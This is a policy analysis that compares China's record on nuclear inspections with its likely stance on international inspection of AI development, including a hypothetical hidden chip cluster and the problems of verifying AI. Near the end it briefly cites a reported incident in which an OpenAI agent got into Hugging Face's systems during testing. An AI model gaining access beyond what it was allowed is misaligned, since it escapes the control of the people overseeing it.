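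China could have made a partial legal case for its vote. Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it had to declare any reactor it was building. Its duty to open other sites was less clear, because Amano never requested a special inspection, although Washington had urged him to. China might also have had Libya in mind. NATO aircraft had been bombing Libya since March under a Council resolution that China had let through by abstaining, and Beijing had reason to be wary of referring another Arab government to the Council.

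The Syrian vote fits poorly with the alignment explanation. In November 2011, five months later, China voted for a Board resolution on Iran's suspected weapons research, although Iran was a much more valuable partner than Syria. If China had voted only according to its interest in the target, it should have shielded Iran and been tougher on Syria. One difference is that only the Syrian resolution sent the case to the Security Council. China seems to have cared more about what the case might lead to than about which country was being inspected.

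### Australia's submarines

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership that would supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarine reactors run on uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent, which is also suitable for bombs. Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Its safeguards agreement contains a standard clause that no country had ever used. The clause allows a government to take nuclear material out of normal safeguards for non-weapon military uses such as propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

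China has demanded stricter treatment for Australia than this clause seems to require. It argues that two nuclear-weapon states would be handing a non-nuclear-weapon state tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, contrary to the purpose of the NPT, and that existing safeguards cannot ensure the uranium stays in the submarines. It wants all IAEA members to settle the terms by consensus, and says the three partners should not go ahead until that happens. In September 2022 China sought support for its position at the IAEA's General Conference, but gave up when it could not find a majority.

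Inspectors cannot measure fuel sealed inside a submarine at sea, and governments with worse intentions could copy the AUKUS arrangement. The partners reply that Australia will receive complete, welded reactors, will not enrich or reprocess uranium, and will agree on verification measures with the IAEA.

China's preferred procedure, a consensus rule, is harder to defend because it would let any member, including China, block Australia's arrangement indefinitely. China took nearly the opposite position on Iran in September 2026, when it complained that the Board was politicising a technical matter. China also operates its own nuclear-powered submarines without safeguards on their fuel, as the NPT allows.

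### Water from Fukushima

Japan began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water before releasing it. The IAEA reviewed the plan at Japan's request and concluded in July 2023 that it met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

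China did not consider that verdict sufficient. It banned Japanese seafood on the day the release began and demanded long-term monitoring in which neighbouring countries could take their own samples. Japan agreed to this in September 2024 under an IAEA framework, and Chinese scientists took their first samples the following month. China lifted the ban for most of Japan in June 2025. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use force. Beijing then halted the imports again, reportedly citing a need for more monitoring of the water.

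China used an argument familiar from arms control when it refused to rely on the operator's data, or even on the IAEA's assessment, without samples of its own. The United States had made much the same argument about North Korea's plutonium in 2008, when China's draft avoided the word "sampling". However, testing water for safety is very different from searching for a hidden weapons plant, and China's demand exposed no Japanese military secrets.

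No treaty clearly gives a country the right to sample a neighbour's waste water, so Japan had no established duty to grant the access China wanted. Chinese nuclear plants also discharge tritium, in some cases more each year than Japan planned to release at Fukushima, and China has not offered its neighbours the same access. Beijing replies that water from a normally running reactor has not touched melted fuel. That difference is a good reason to test Fukushima's water for other radioactive substances, but tritium is the same from either source.

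### How the explanations score

In the table, "yes" means an explanation predicts what China did, and "no" means it predicts the opposite. "Mixed" means it fits only part of the case or makes conflicting predictions. A dash means it makes no prediction.

| Case | Sovereignty | Self-exemption | Legality | Substitute for force | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993: voted against referral | Yes | No | No | – | Yes |
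| Iraq, 1999: abstained on new inspectors | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Iraq, 2002–03: voted for unlimited access and wanted inspections to continue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| North Korea, 2003–09: supported referral and orders to admit inspectors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Iran, 2006–15: supported referral and compulsory access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Syria, 2011: voted against referral | Yes | No | Mixed | – | Mixed |
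| North Korea, 2016–22: supported cargo searches and heavy sanctions, then vetoed more | – | – | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, since 2020: voted against every Board resolution | Yes | No | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Australia, since 2021: demanded stricter safeguards | No | Yes | Mixed | – | Yes |
| Japan, since 2023: demanded its own samples | No | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| China's nuclear sites: allows inspection only of plants it lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
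| China's chemical plants: has received more than 700 inspections | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |

Several of these entries are judgement calls, but sovereignty would still fail as a general explanation if one or two were changed. China voted to force inspectors on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and it used an import ban to get its own scientists into Japan's monitoring. Chinese diplomats do appeal to sovereignty, but when Zhang did so over Iraq in 2002, China also voted for almost unlimited access.

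Self-exemption also fails as a general explanation, though it describes China's nuclear weapons programme well. China lets chemical weapons inspectors into its factories, and it signed a test-ban treaty that would let other governments send inspectors to Lop Nor. Self-exemption also doesn't explain why China would protect Syria or Iran. China might do so to avoid precedents that others could later use against it, and it reportedly worried about precedent when the Council considered sanctions on North Korea in 1993. But a government that voted mainly to avoid precedents would hardly have accepted resolution 1441.

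China's arguments follow legal obligations more closely than its votes do. In June 2020 it voted against asking Iran to open two sites, although the IAEA had requested access under the Additional Protocol. A legal duty that China never votes to enforce does not explain its votes, even though China could say that it supports the duty and opposes only the pressure.

The evidence is still consistent with the idea that China uses inspection as a substitute for force, but only some of the cases clearly test that idea, and Iran now complicates it. In 2003 China wanted inspections to continue so that there would be no war. In November 2026 it endorsed a statement that full inspections could resume in Iran only after military action and threats had ended. China may have concluded from the bombing of plants under IAEA safeguards that inspection no longer protects a country from attack. If so, it still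 wants to prevent war but has lost confidence in inspection as a way to do it. Alternatively, China may simply be supporting Iran.

No case contradicts the alignment explanation outright, partly because the explanation is so flexible. It best fits the recent disputes over Iran, Australia and Japan, where China's relations with the target and with Washington supported the same position. It fits less well in February 2003, when China voted to report its North Korean ally to the Security Council while Russia abstained.

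The strength of the evidence could explain China's votes on North Korea in 1993 and 2003 and on Syria in 2011, but it doesn't explain two of its positions on Iran. In November 2011 China supported a resolution on suspected weapons research that Iran denied, and in September 2026 it opposed a referral even though Iran was openly keeping inspectors out of its bombed plants.

### Where the evidence cannot separate them

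In the years when China was most helpful, it is hard to tell whether it was aligning itself with the United States or trying to restrain it from going to war. In the talks with Iran before 2015, and again over North Korea in 2017, the United States was both threatening force and asking for China's vote. The two motives can be told apart only in a few cases, such as March 2003.

China would act the same way at its own nuclear sites whether it was exempting itself or following the law, because the law exempts it. The proposed ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons would test which explanation is right. China says it supports the ban, but negotiations have not begun.

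Self-exemption and alignment could both explain China's position on Australia and Japan, since both countries are American allies and China would not face the same checks. Brazil may help to separate the two explanations. It is a friend of China, is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and has begun discussing an arrangement with the IAEA under the same type of clause as Australia. If Beijing insists that all IAEA members must approve Brazil's terms too, its view of naval fuel will look more consistent. The comparison is imperfect, because Brazil plans to make its own fuel instead of importing weapons-grade uranium.

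### Learning, adaptation or a different way of thinking

Scholars have mostly studied why China joined arms control treaties in the 1990s after criticising them for years. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston set out two possibilities in the title of a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*. Learning would mean that Chinese officials had come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous and that rules against it served China. Adaptation would mean that they had changed China's behaviour to gain benefits or avoid bad consequences, while their beliefs stayed much the same. A government that has only adapted may change its behaviour again when the pressure eases.

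Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, emphasise outside pressure and China's concern for its image. Their best example is the test ban. After France stopped testing in January 1996, China was the only country still carrying out tests. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995 and restored it in 1997, after China had stopped testing and signed the test ban treaty. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested against the tests at Lop Nor, near their borders. When China announced in July 1996 that it would stop testing, it said it was responding in part to an appeal from countries without nuclear weapons. It signed the treaty despite deep reservations among its military scientists.

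Gill and Medeiros also found that China's openness was easy to reverse. China reported its arms trade to a UN register every year until the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan there, then stopped in protest.

Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, rejects the idea that Chinese officials learned to think like Americans. In her account, China cooperated when its leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas. Washington had made NPT membership a condition for fully implementing a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement, and China's nuclear industry wanted the technology. But China joined the treaty only in 1992, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, cut their long-range weapons and withdraw many smaller ones. By then many developing countries had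 also joined, which made the treaty more legitimate in Beijing's eyes.

According to Gallagher, the two governments also want different things from openness. American officials want to know how many weapons China has and where they are. Chinese officials care more about whether the United States regards China as an enemy, so they attach great weight to declarations such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese experts accept verification as an "integral part" of a treaty, but may reject the same measure when it is proposed on its own. They also worry that stronger countries will use on-site inspections to spy. Gallagher says this fear has some basis, since Americans have often demanded transparency to open up a closed country or gather intelligence about it.

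The assumptions Gallagher describes help to explain why China refused in 2025 to let experts develop verification models before there is a treaty to verify. They explain less about Iran, because they have lasted for decades and China's position has shifted. China co-sponsored a Board resolution on Iran in 2012 but opposed every one from 2020, although Iran's safeguards agreement had not changed. Something else must have changed in between, and the obvious candidate is China's relations with Washington.

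China's votes on Iran also count against the learning account. If Beijing had come to value safeguards for their own sake, its support for access should have survived a quarrel with the United States. Some of that support did survive, as China was still helping to fund the IAEA's work in Iran in 2025, but its votes changed completely. Gallagher sees a link between China's views and its experience as a target of pressure. China became more careful about nuclear exports as its trade and contact with the outside world grew, which is consistent with its advice to engage Iran and North Korea instead of relying on sanctions. But Gallagher also reports that the threat of American sanctions made China more cautious, which suggests that pressure can work too.

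More recent studies describe China as wanting to write arms control rules but reluctant to open its own arsenal to inspection. *China's Role in Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) found Beijing willing to do more in arms control but still mostly passive. *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (Mokry, 2026) notes that the November 2025 white paper contains no numerical limits or verification measures for China's nuclear forces, and that it treats transparency as each country's own decision.

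China's secrecy about its weapons does not necessarily mean that it has aggressive plans. A country with few weapons has to hide them so that enough survive a first strike to retaliate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* argues that giving up secrecy could even mean that China was moving away from a defensive posture. This argument for secrecy weakens as China's arsenal grows.

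China's passivity may also stem from its bureaucracy. The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020) describes a system in which several institutions can block a proposal, and strategists who know little about arms control and distrust it. A Chinese vote in Vienna may therefore reflect a compromise in Beijing, or the safest instruction to send. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because China does not publish its internal debates. Zhao's *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022), which deals directly with this subject, also draws on public sources.

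### The charge of a double standard

Critics can argue that China has voted to send inspectors wherever they wished to go in Iran and North Korea but does not let any inspector count its own warheads. The Australian and Japanese cases strengthen this argument, because in them China asked for checks that it does not accept at its own submarine bases or power stations.

China replies that the NPT assigns unequal duties, since Iran promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material and China did not. This is legally correct, and it applies equally to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The United States and Russia allowed each other to inspect nuclear missile bases for many years, but under separate bilateral treaties.

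Chinese officials also accuse Washington of exempting itself. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported a list of complaints from a Chinese official named Fu, including that the United States had blocked negotiations on verifying the ban on biological weapons. VOA judged some of the complaints partly true. The United States did reject a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. China is therefore not unusual among powerful countries, but that does not make its own conduct more consistent.

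China's legal argument for why inspectors may search Iran but not China relies on the NPT's two classes of membership. This is awkward because, according to Gallagher, China refused to sign the treaty in 1968 on the grounds that the same division discriminated against developing countries. The division also came with a promise to negotiate on disarmament, which China says the United States and Russia must act on first.

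The reply that treaty duties decide who must admit inspectors also commits China to more than it has recently been willing to support. On that reasoning, Iran must admit inspectors to Natanz and Fordow, and China has no legal reason to make their return depend on how safe Iran feels. It is hard for China to defend its own exemption convincingly by pointing to the treaty while helping Iran postpone what the treaty requires.

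## Would China back inspection of other states' AI development?

The United States and China could agree to inspect each other's AI development, as Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile bases. They could also write rules together for other countries and send inspectors there, as they did in Iran. China's record on Iran and North Korea is mainly a guide to how it might approach rules for other countries, since those inspections never covered its own nuclear programme. Neither government is known to have proposed such rules for AI, and China has not mentioned inspection in its recent public statements on AI. The detailed plans come from researchers and AI companies.

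### The draft agreements

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about the dangers of AI, published one of the most detailed plans, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They define superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans at every mental task, and fear that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction.

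The draft limits training, the computation in which an AI model learns from data. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that leading companies passed several years ago. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

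The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in training, so 16 would perform about 6.4 × 10^15 a second. Sixteen hidden H100s would therefore need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

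The coalition would look for hidden chips using sales records, data on power use, whistleblowers, national intelligence and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, because the draft bans research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train. These measures would be at least as intrusive as those in the 2015 Iran deal, but they would apply to every member, including China.

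The coalition would deny countries outside the agreement AI chips and the machines for making them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If one of these countries still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could turn to "other means at their disposal", a phrase wide enough to cover sabotage or air strikes. Countries that joined could expect security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. The NPT is less strict with countries that stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, so they never had to place all their nuclear material under safeguards.

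Scher and colleagues say the agreement has to cover everyone because a pause by the leading countries alone would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The idea of an AI inspectorate predates this draft. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, which could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They did not explain what this agency should do about governments that refused to join. Later that year Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would have the sole right to build the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work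 everywhere else.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder scheme in 2023, modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation and for preventing money laundering. An international organisation would certify whole countries. Members could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries or to buy products made with their AI. A country could keep inspectors out, but it would lose trade.

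China would probably care as much about who makes the decisions as about what inspectors may do. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first two members are the United States and China. While they are the only members, neither could outvote the other. China has no such protection on the IAEA's Board, where it has lost nine votes on Iran since 2020.

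### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping decided to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, at talks in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI accidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

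Both governments announced the result on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and hold another exchange in November. The quoted passages do not mention inspection or other countries.

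The incident channel is also vague. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. A government could use such a channel to describe an accident without letting foreigners verify its account.

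It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Public accounts of the summit do not describe a session of the dialogue separate from the presidents' conversation.

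Official wording comes closest to addressing third states in China's summary of the September talks. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That could cover a terrorist group or a reckless foreign government, but neither is mentioned in the reported wording.

At the September summit, China and the US both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Seventeen days earlier, China had voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council. The two powers can therefore agree on what a third state must not do but disagree about how to enforce that limit.

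### China's own proposals

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for making AI rules. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson calls for a global system based on "broad-based consensus" and says no country can find effective solutions alone. The day before, Chinese authorities had released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework. It classifies AI risks and recommends technical and regulatory measures, but the ministry's account of it does not mention international inspectors.

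China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, is more specific about misuse, calling on countries to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals. It also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and discussing a new international institution within the UN. But it opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and many governments would describe a two-power coalition that denied them chips as such a group.

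China repeated that objection in August 2026, when reporters asked about an American plan to tell partner countries they could not also join rival AI initiatives. In Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry replies that all countries may choose their own partners and asks others to respect "digital sovereignty". A government that wanted to keep inspectors out of its data centres could cite that reply to China.

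China has also reacted coolly to calls for restraint. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI urged AI companies to slow their most advanced work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). If Beijing suspects that a slowdown is meant to preserve an American lead, it will suspect the same of inspections.

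Britain has come closest to getting outside checks on AI onto the diplomatic agenda. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. China is a G20 member, so it will have to respond at some point, but it had apparently not replied publicly by early December.

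China's relations with Britain give little reason to expect its support for inspections. In early November, Britain's cyber security agency reportedly predicted that China would use AI for hacking. Beijing rebuked Britain and called for new international rules on AI and cyber security under the UN (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

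None of these Chinese statements on AI mentions sending inspectors into another country or receiving them at home. That omission is weak evidence of how China would vote, because Beijing had no reason to address a proposal that no government had made. According to a commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for its dialogue with Washington.

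### A hidden cluster, from declaration to penalty

Suppose an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted is in force, and a medium-sized country on good terms with both Beijing and Washington has joined it. The country has declared two data centres, but 4,000 H100s have disappeared from its sales records, and a warehouse near the capital has started to draw about six megawatts of power. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the missing chips could perform 1.6 × 10^18 operations a second and complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

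The country should have declared the warehouse, and China would probably agree. In 2008 China voted for a Security Council resolution stating that Iran could not unilaterally suspend the rule requiring it to declare nuclear facilities at the design stage. That vote is a strong precedent for the duty to declare but a weaker one for enforcing it, because China blamed Washington when Iran suspended the rule in 2021. If the country had never joined the agreement, the nearest precedent would be the Council's order to North Korea in 2006, which came only after a nuclear test.

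**Routine visits.** Inspectors go to the two declared data centres, compare the chips' serial numbers with a register and check what the chips have been used to compute. The evidence that China would support this is strong. China still accepts routine safeguards in Iran and has helped to pay for them, and it has received hundreds of inspections at its own chemical plants. But inspectors on these visits would not find the warehouse, just as inspectors carrying out routine safeguards in Iraq failed to find its secret nuclear programme.

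China has taken conflicting positions on whether inspectors should be able to enter a site when the government refuses, as it might with an army-owned warehouse. China agreed in 2015 that a majority could order Iran to open a site, and in the test-ban treaty it accepted inspections approved by 30 of 51 governments. But in 2020 it voted against asking Iran to open two sites, and in November 2026 it endorsed a statement that would leave the bombed plants closed to inspectors until Iran no longer faced threats.

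China's support for an inspection might depend on where the suspicion came from. After the *Yinhe* affair, it tried to keep national intelligence out of the test-ban treaty. It would find electricity bills and missing serial numbers harder to dismiss than an American intelligence report, especially if the inspectorate had collected the evidence itself.

Inspectors would also need quick access. Under the Iran deal's 24-day procedure, the cluster could finish three forbidden runs before inspectors got in. Even the test ban's one-week deadline would give it time to nearly finish one. China has accepted faster access on paper in the chemical weapons treaty. It also accepted faster access in practice in Iraq, but only when the likely alternative was an American invasion.

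When a state refuses inspection, the inspectorate refers the case to a political body. The IAEA's Board has voted on five such referrals, involving North Korea, Iran and Syria. China supported two, in 2003 and 2006, and opposed the other three, including the most recent two. This record is weak evidence that China would vote to refer a friendly government, even one that was openly defying inspectors. If the case went to the Security Council, as China's preference for the UN suggests it would, China could also veto any action that followed.

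China last voted for heavy sanctions in December 2017, against North Korea, when war seemed possible. To support similar sanctions over a large data center, it would have to see the data center as almost as dangerous. China might accept a ban on new chips for the sanctioned country but resist anything that affected ordinary trade. It bargained in the same way over Iran.

Force is the only penalty that the precedents consistently suggest China would oppose. In 2002 China insisted that the resolution on Iraq not authorise an attack automatically, and during talks with China and Russia in 2017 the United States dropped a provision allowing navies to board ships by force. China would almost certainly reject any clause that let coalition members bomb a data centre.

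The result would also depend on which country owned the warehouse. Alignment, one of the five explanations for China's nuclear votes, suggests that China would be much stricter with Japan or Australia than with Pakistan. Washington would probably have the opposite preferences. If the council had only two members and each protected its friends, it could punish only a country that was a friend of neither.

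### No treaty exempts China

AI has no equivalent of the NPT's two classes of member. To have other states' AI development inspected, China would have to admit inspectors to its own data centres or persuade other governments to create a new privileged class.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors continuous access to chips in China. China has opened commercial chemical plants to foreign inspectors but has refused to let anyone count its warheads. Officials could see a large data centre as either a commercial or a military site, because the same building may both serve online shoppers and train a military model.

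China would struggle to win support for a system that limits other states' AI development but exempts itself and the United States. It once rejected the NPT for discriminating against developing countries, and it now presents itself as the defender of their right to develop AI. Under such a system, it would have to tell those countries that they could not train models above a limit that Chinese companies exceeded long ago. Inspection of third states may therefore have to wait until the United States and China accept limits themselves.

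### Chips are not uranium

AI chips share some of the features that made Iran's programme possible to monitor. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could number each chip at the factory and track it, as the IAEA did with centrifuge rotors in Iran.

A trained AI model is much easier to hide than uranium. It is a list of numbers, and a model with 70 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket drive. A training run leaves no particles for inspectors to find, and an operator could delete its records in minutes. Inspectors who arrived late might prove that a warehouse had held 4,000 chips, but they could not easily show what the chips had computed.

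Physical limits also make nuclear inspection easier than AI inspection. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. In AI, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would match one of 10^24 FLOP today, and 16 H100s could finish it in about three weeks. The draft bans research partly to slow this trend. China has never had to enforce a comparable ban on scientific work in the nuclear cases.

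Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country can adapt such a model for new purposes with far less computation than it took to train. Limits on training would therefore not cover much of what a third state could do, unless China also restricted what its companies publish. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the questions the US and Chinese governments still have to settle, along with chip controls and how to bring in other countries.

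Inspectors checking AI data centres in a third country could easily find Chinese customers there. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. An inspector who checked what those chips were doing might see a Chinese company's work. China would therefore have to worry about exposing its own secrets even when another country was being inspected, a risk that was small with inspections in Iran and North Korea.

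The two powers' economic leverage over AI also differs from their leverage over North Korea. China handles nearly all of North Korea's official trade, so sanctions could hardly work without it. American controls already keep many advanced chips from other countries, and Bessent believes that China's own chipmakers are many years behind. The United States could therefore deny most newcomers the best chips without China's help. It would need that help mainly to stop Chinese companies from selling their own chips or publishing powerful models, and both measures would cost China business.

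There is also no AI equivalent of the IAEA, which has trained staff and decades of practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US system in which many agencies share the work on AI but none is clearly responsible for testing models or for talks with China, and a similar problem in China. The two governments would have to settle who speaks for each of them before they could jointly run inspections in other countries.

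### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point first to China's recent votes on Iran. China would not press Iran to admit inspectors, even though a treaty clearly required Iran to do so. A country accused of hiding an AI cluster would have no such duty unless it had signed a new agreement, so China is unlikely to force it to accept inspection.

Relations with Washington have also changed since China was most helpful on Iran. In July 2026 Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China is itself a target of the chip controls it would have to help apply to others. It refused to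 join the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative and would probably see an American-led chip blockade in much the same way.

The American government may be an equal obstacle. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation to keep the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). While Washington refuses to negotiate, Xi risks little by taking this position, and nobody has yet tested how much inspection China would support.

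### The case for a shared interest

However, China's nuclear record before 2018 suggests that it might support AI inspections. China and the United States disagreed about a great deal, but neither wanted more nuclear-armed states, and they voted together for inspections of Iran and North Korea. They may come to feel the same way about AI, since a newcomer could use it for cyberattacks or to help design a biological weapon, and the victims could be in either country.

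China's own interest in inspecting other countries would grow if it and the United States first limited their own AI development. While the two are racing, a third country's cluster of 4,000 chips is a minor concern. Once both have stopped, the same cluster could be used to overtake them, and each would suspect the other of moving its work there. Limits on newcomers could also help Chinese companies, because countries that cannot train their own models would have to use foreign ones.

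AI accidents could change the politics of inspection faster than treaties could. Tsinghua CISS cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing, and argues that such events make communication between the US and Chinese governments more vital. Because that incident began in an American laboratory, it gives Beijing a reason to want information about the United States, but only an indirect reason to want inspectors in other countries.

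China may find it easier to support a duty that every government enforces at home. In 2004 it joined a unanimous vote for Security Council resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments report to a committee on what they have done, but no inspectors verify this. A similar resolution on AI would fit China's preference for the UN and its stated concern about terrorists, and would place few demands on China's partners. However, it would do little to find a hidden cluster run by a government.
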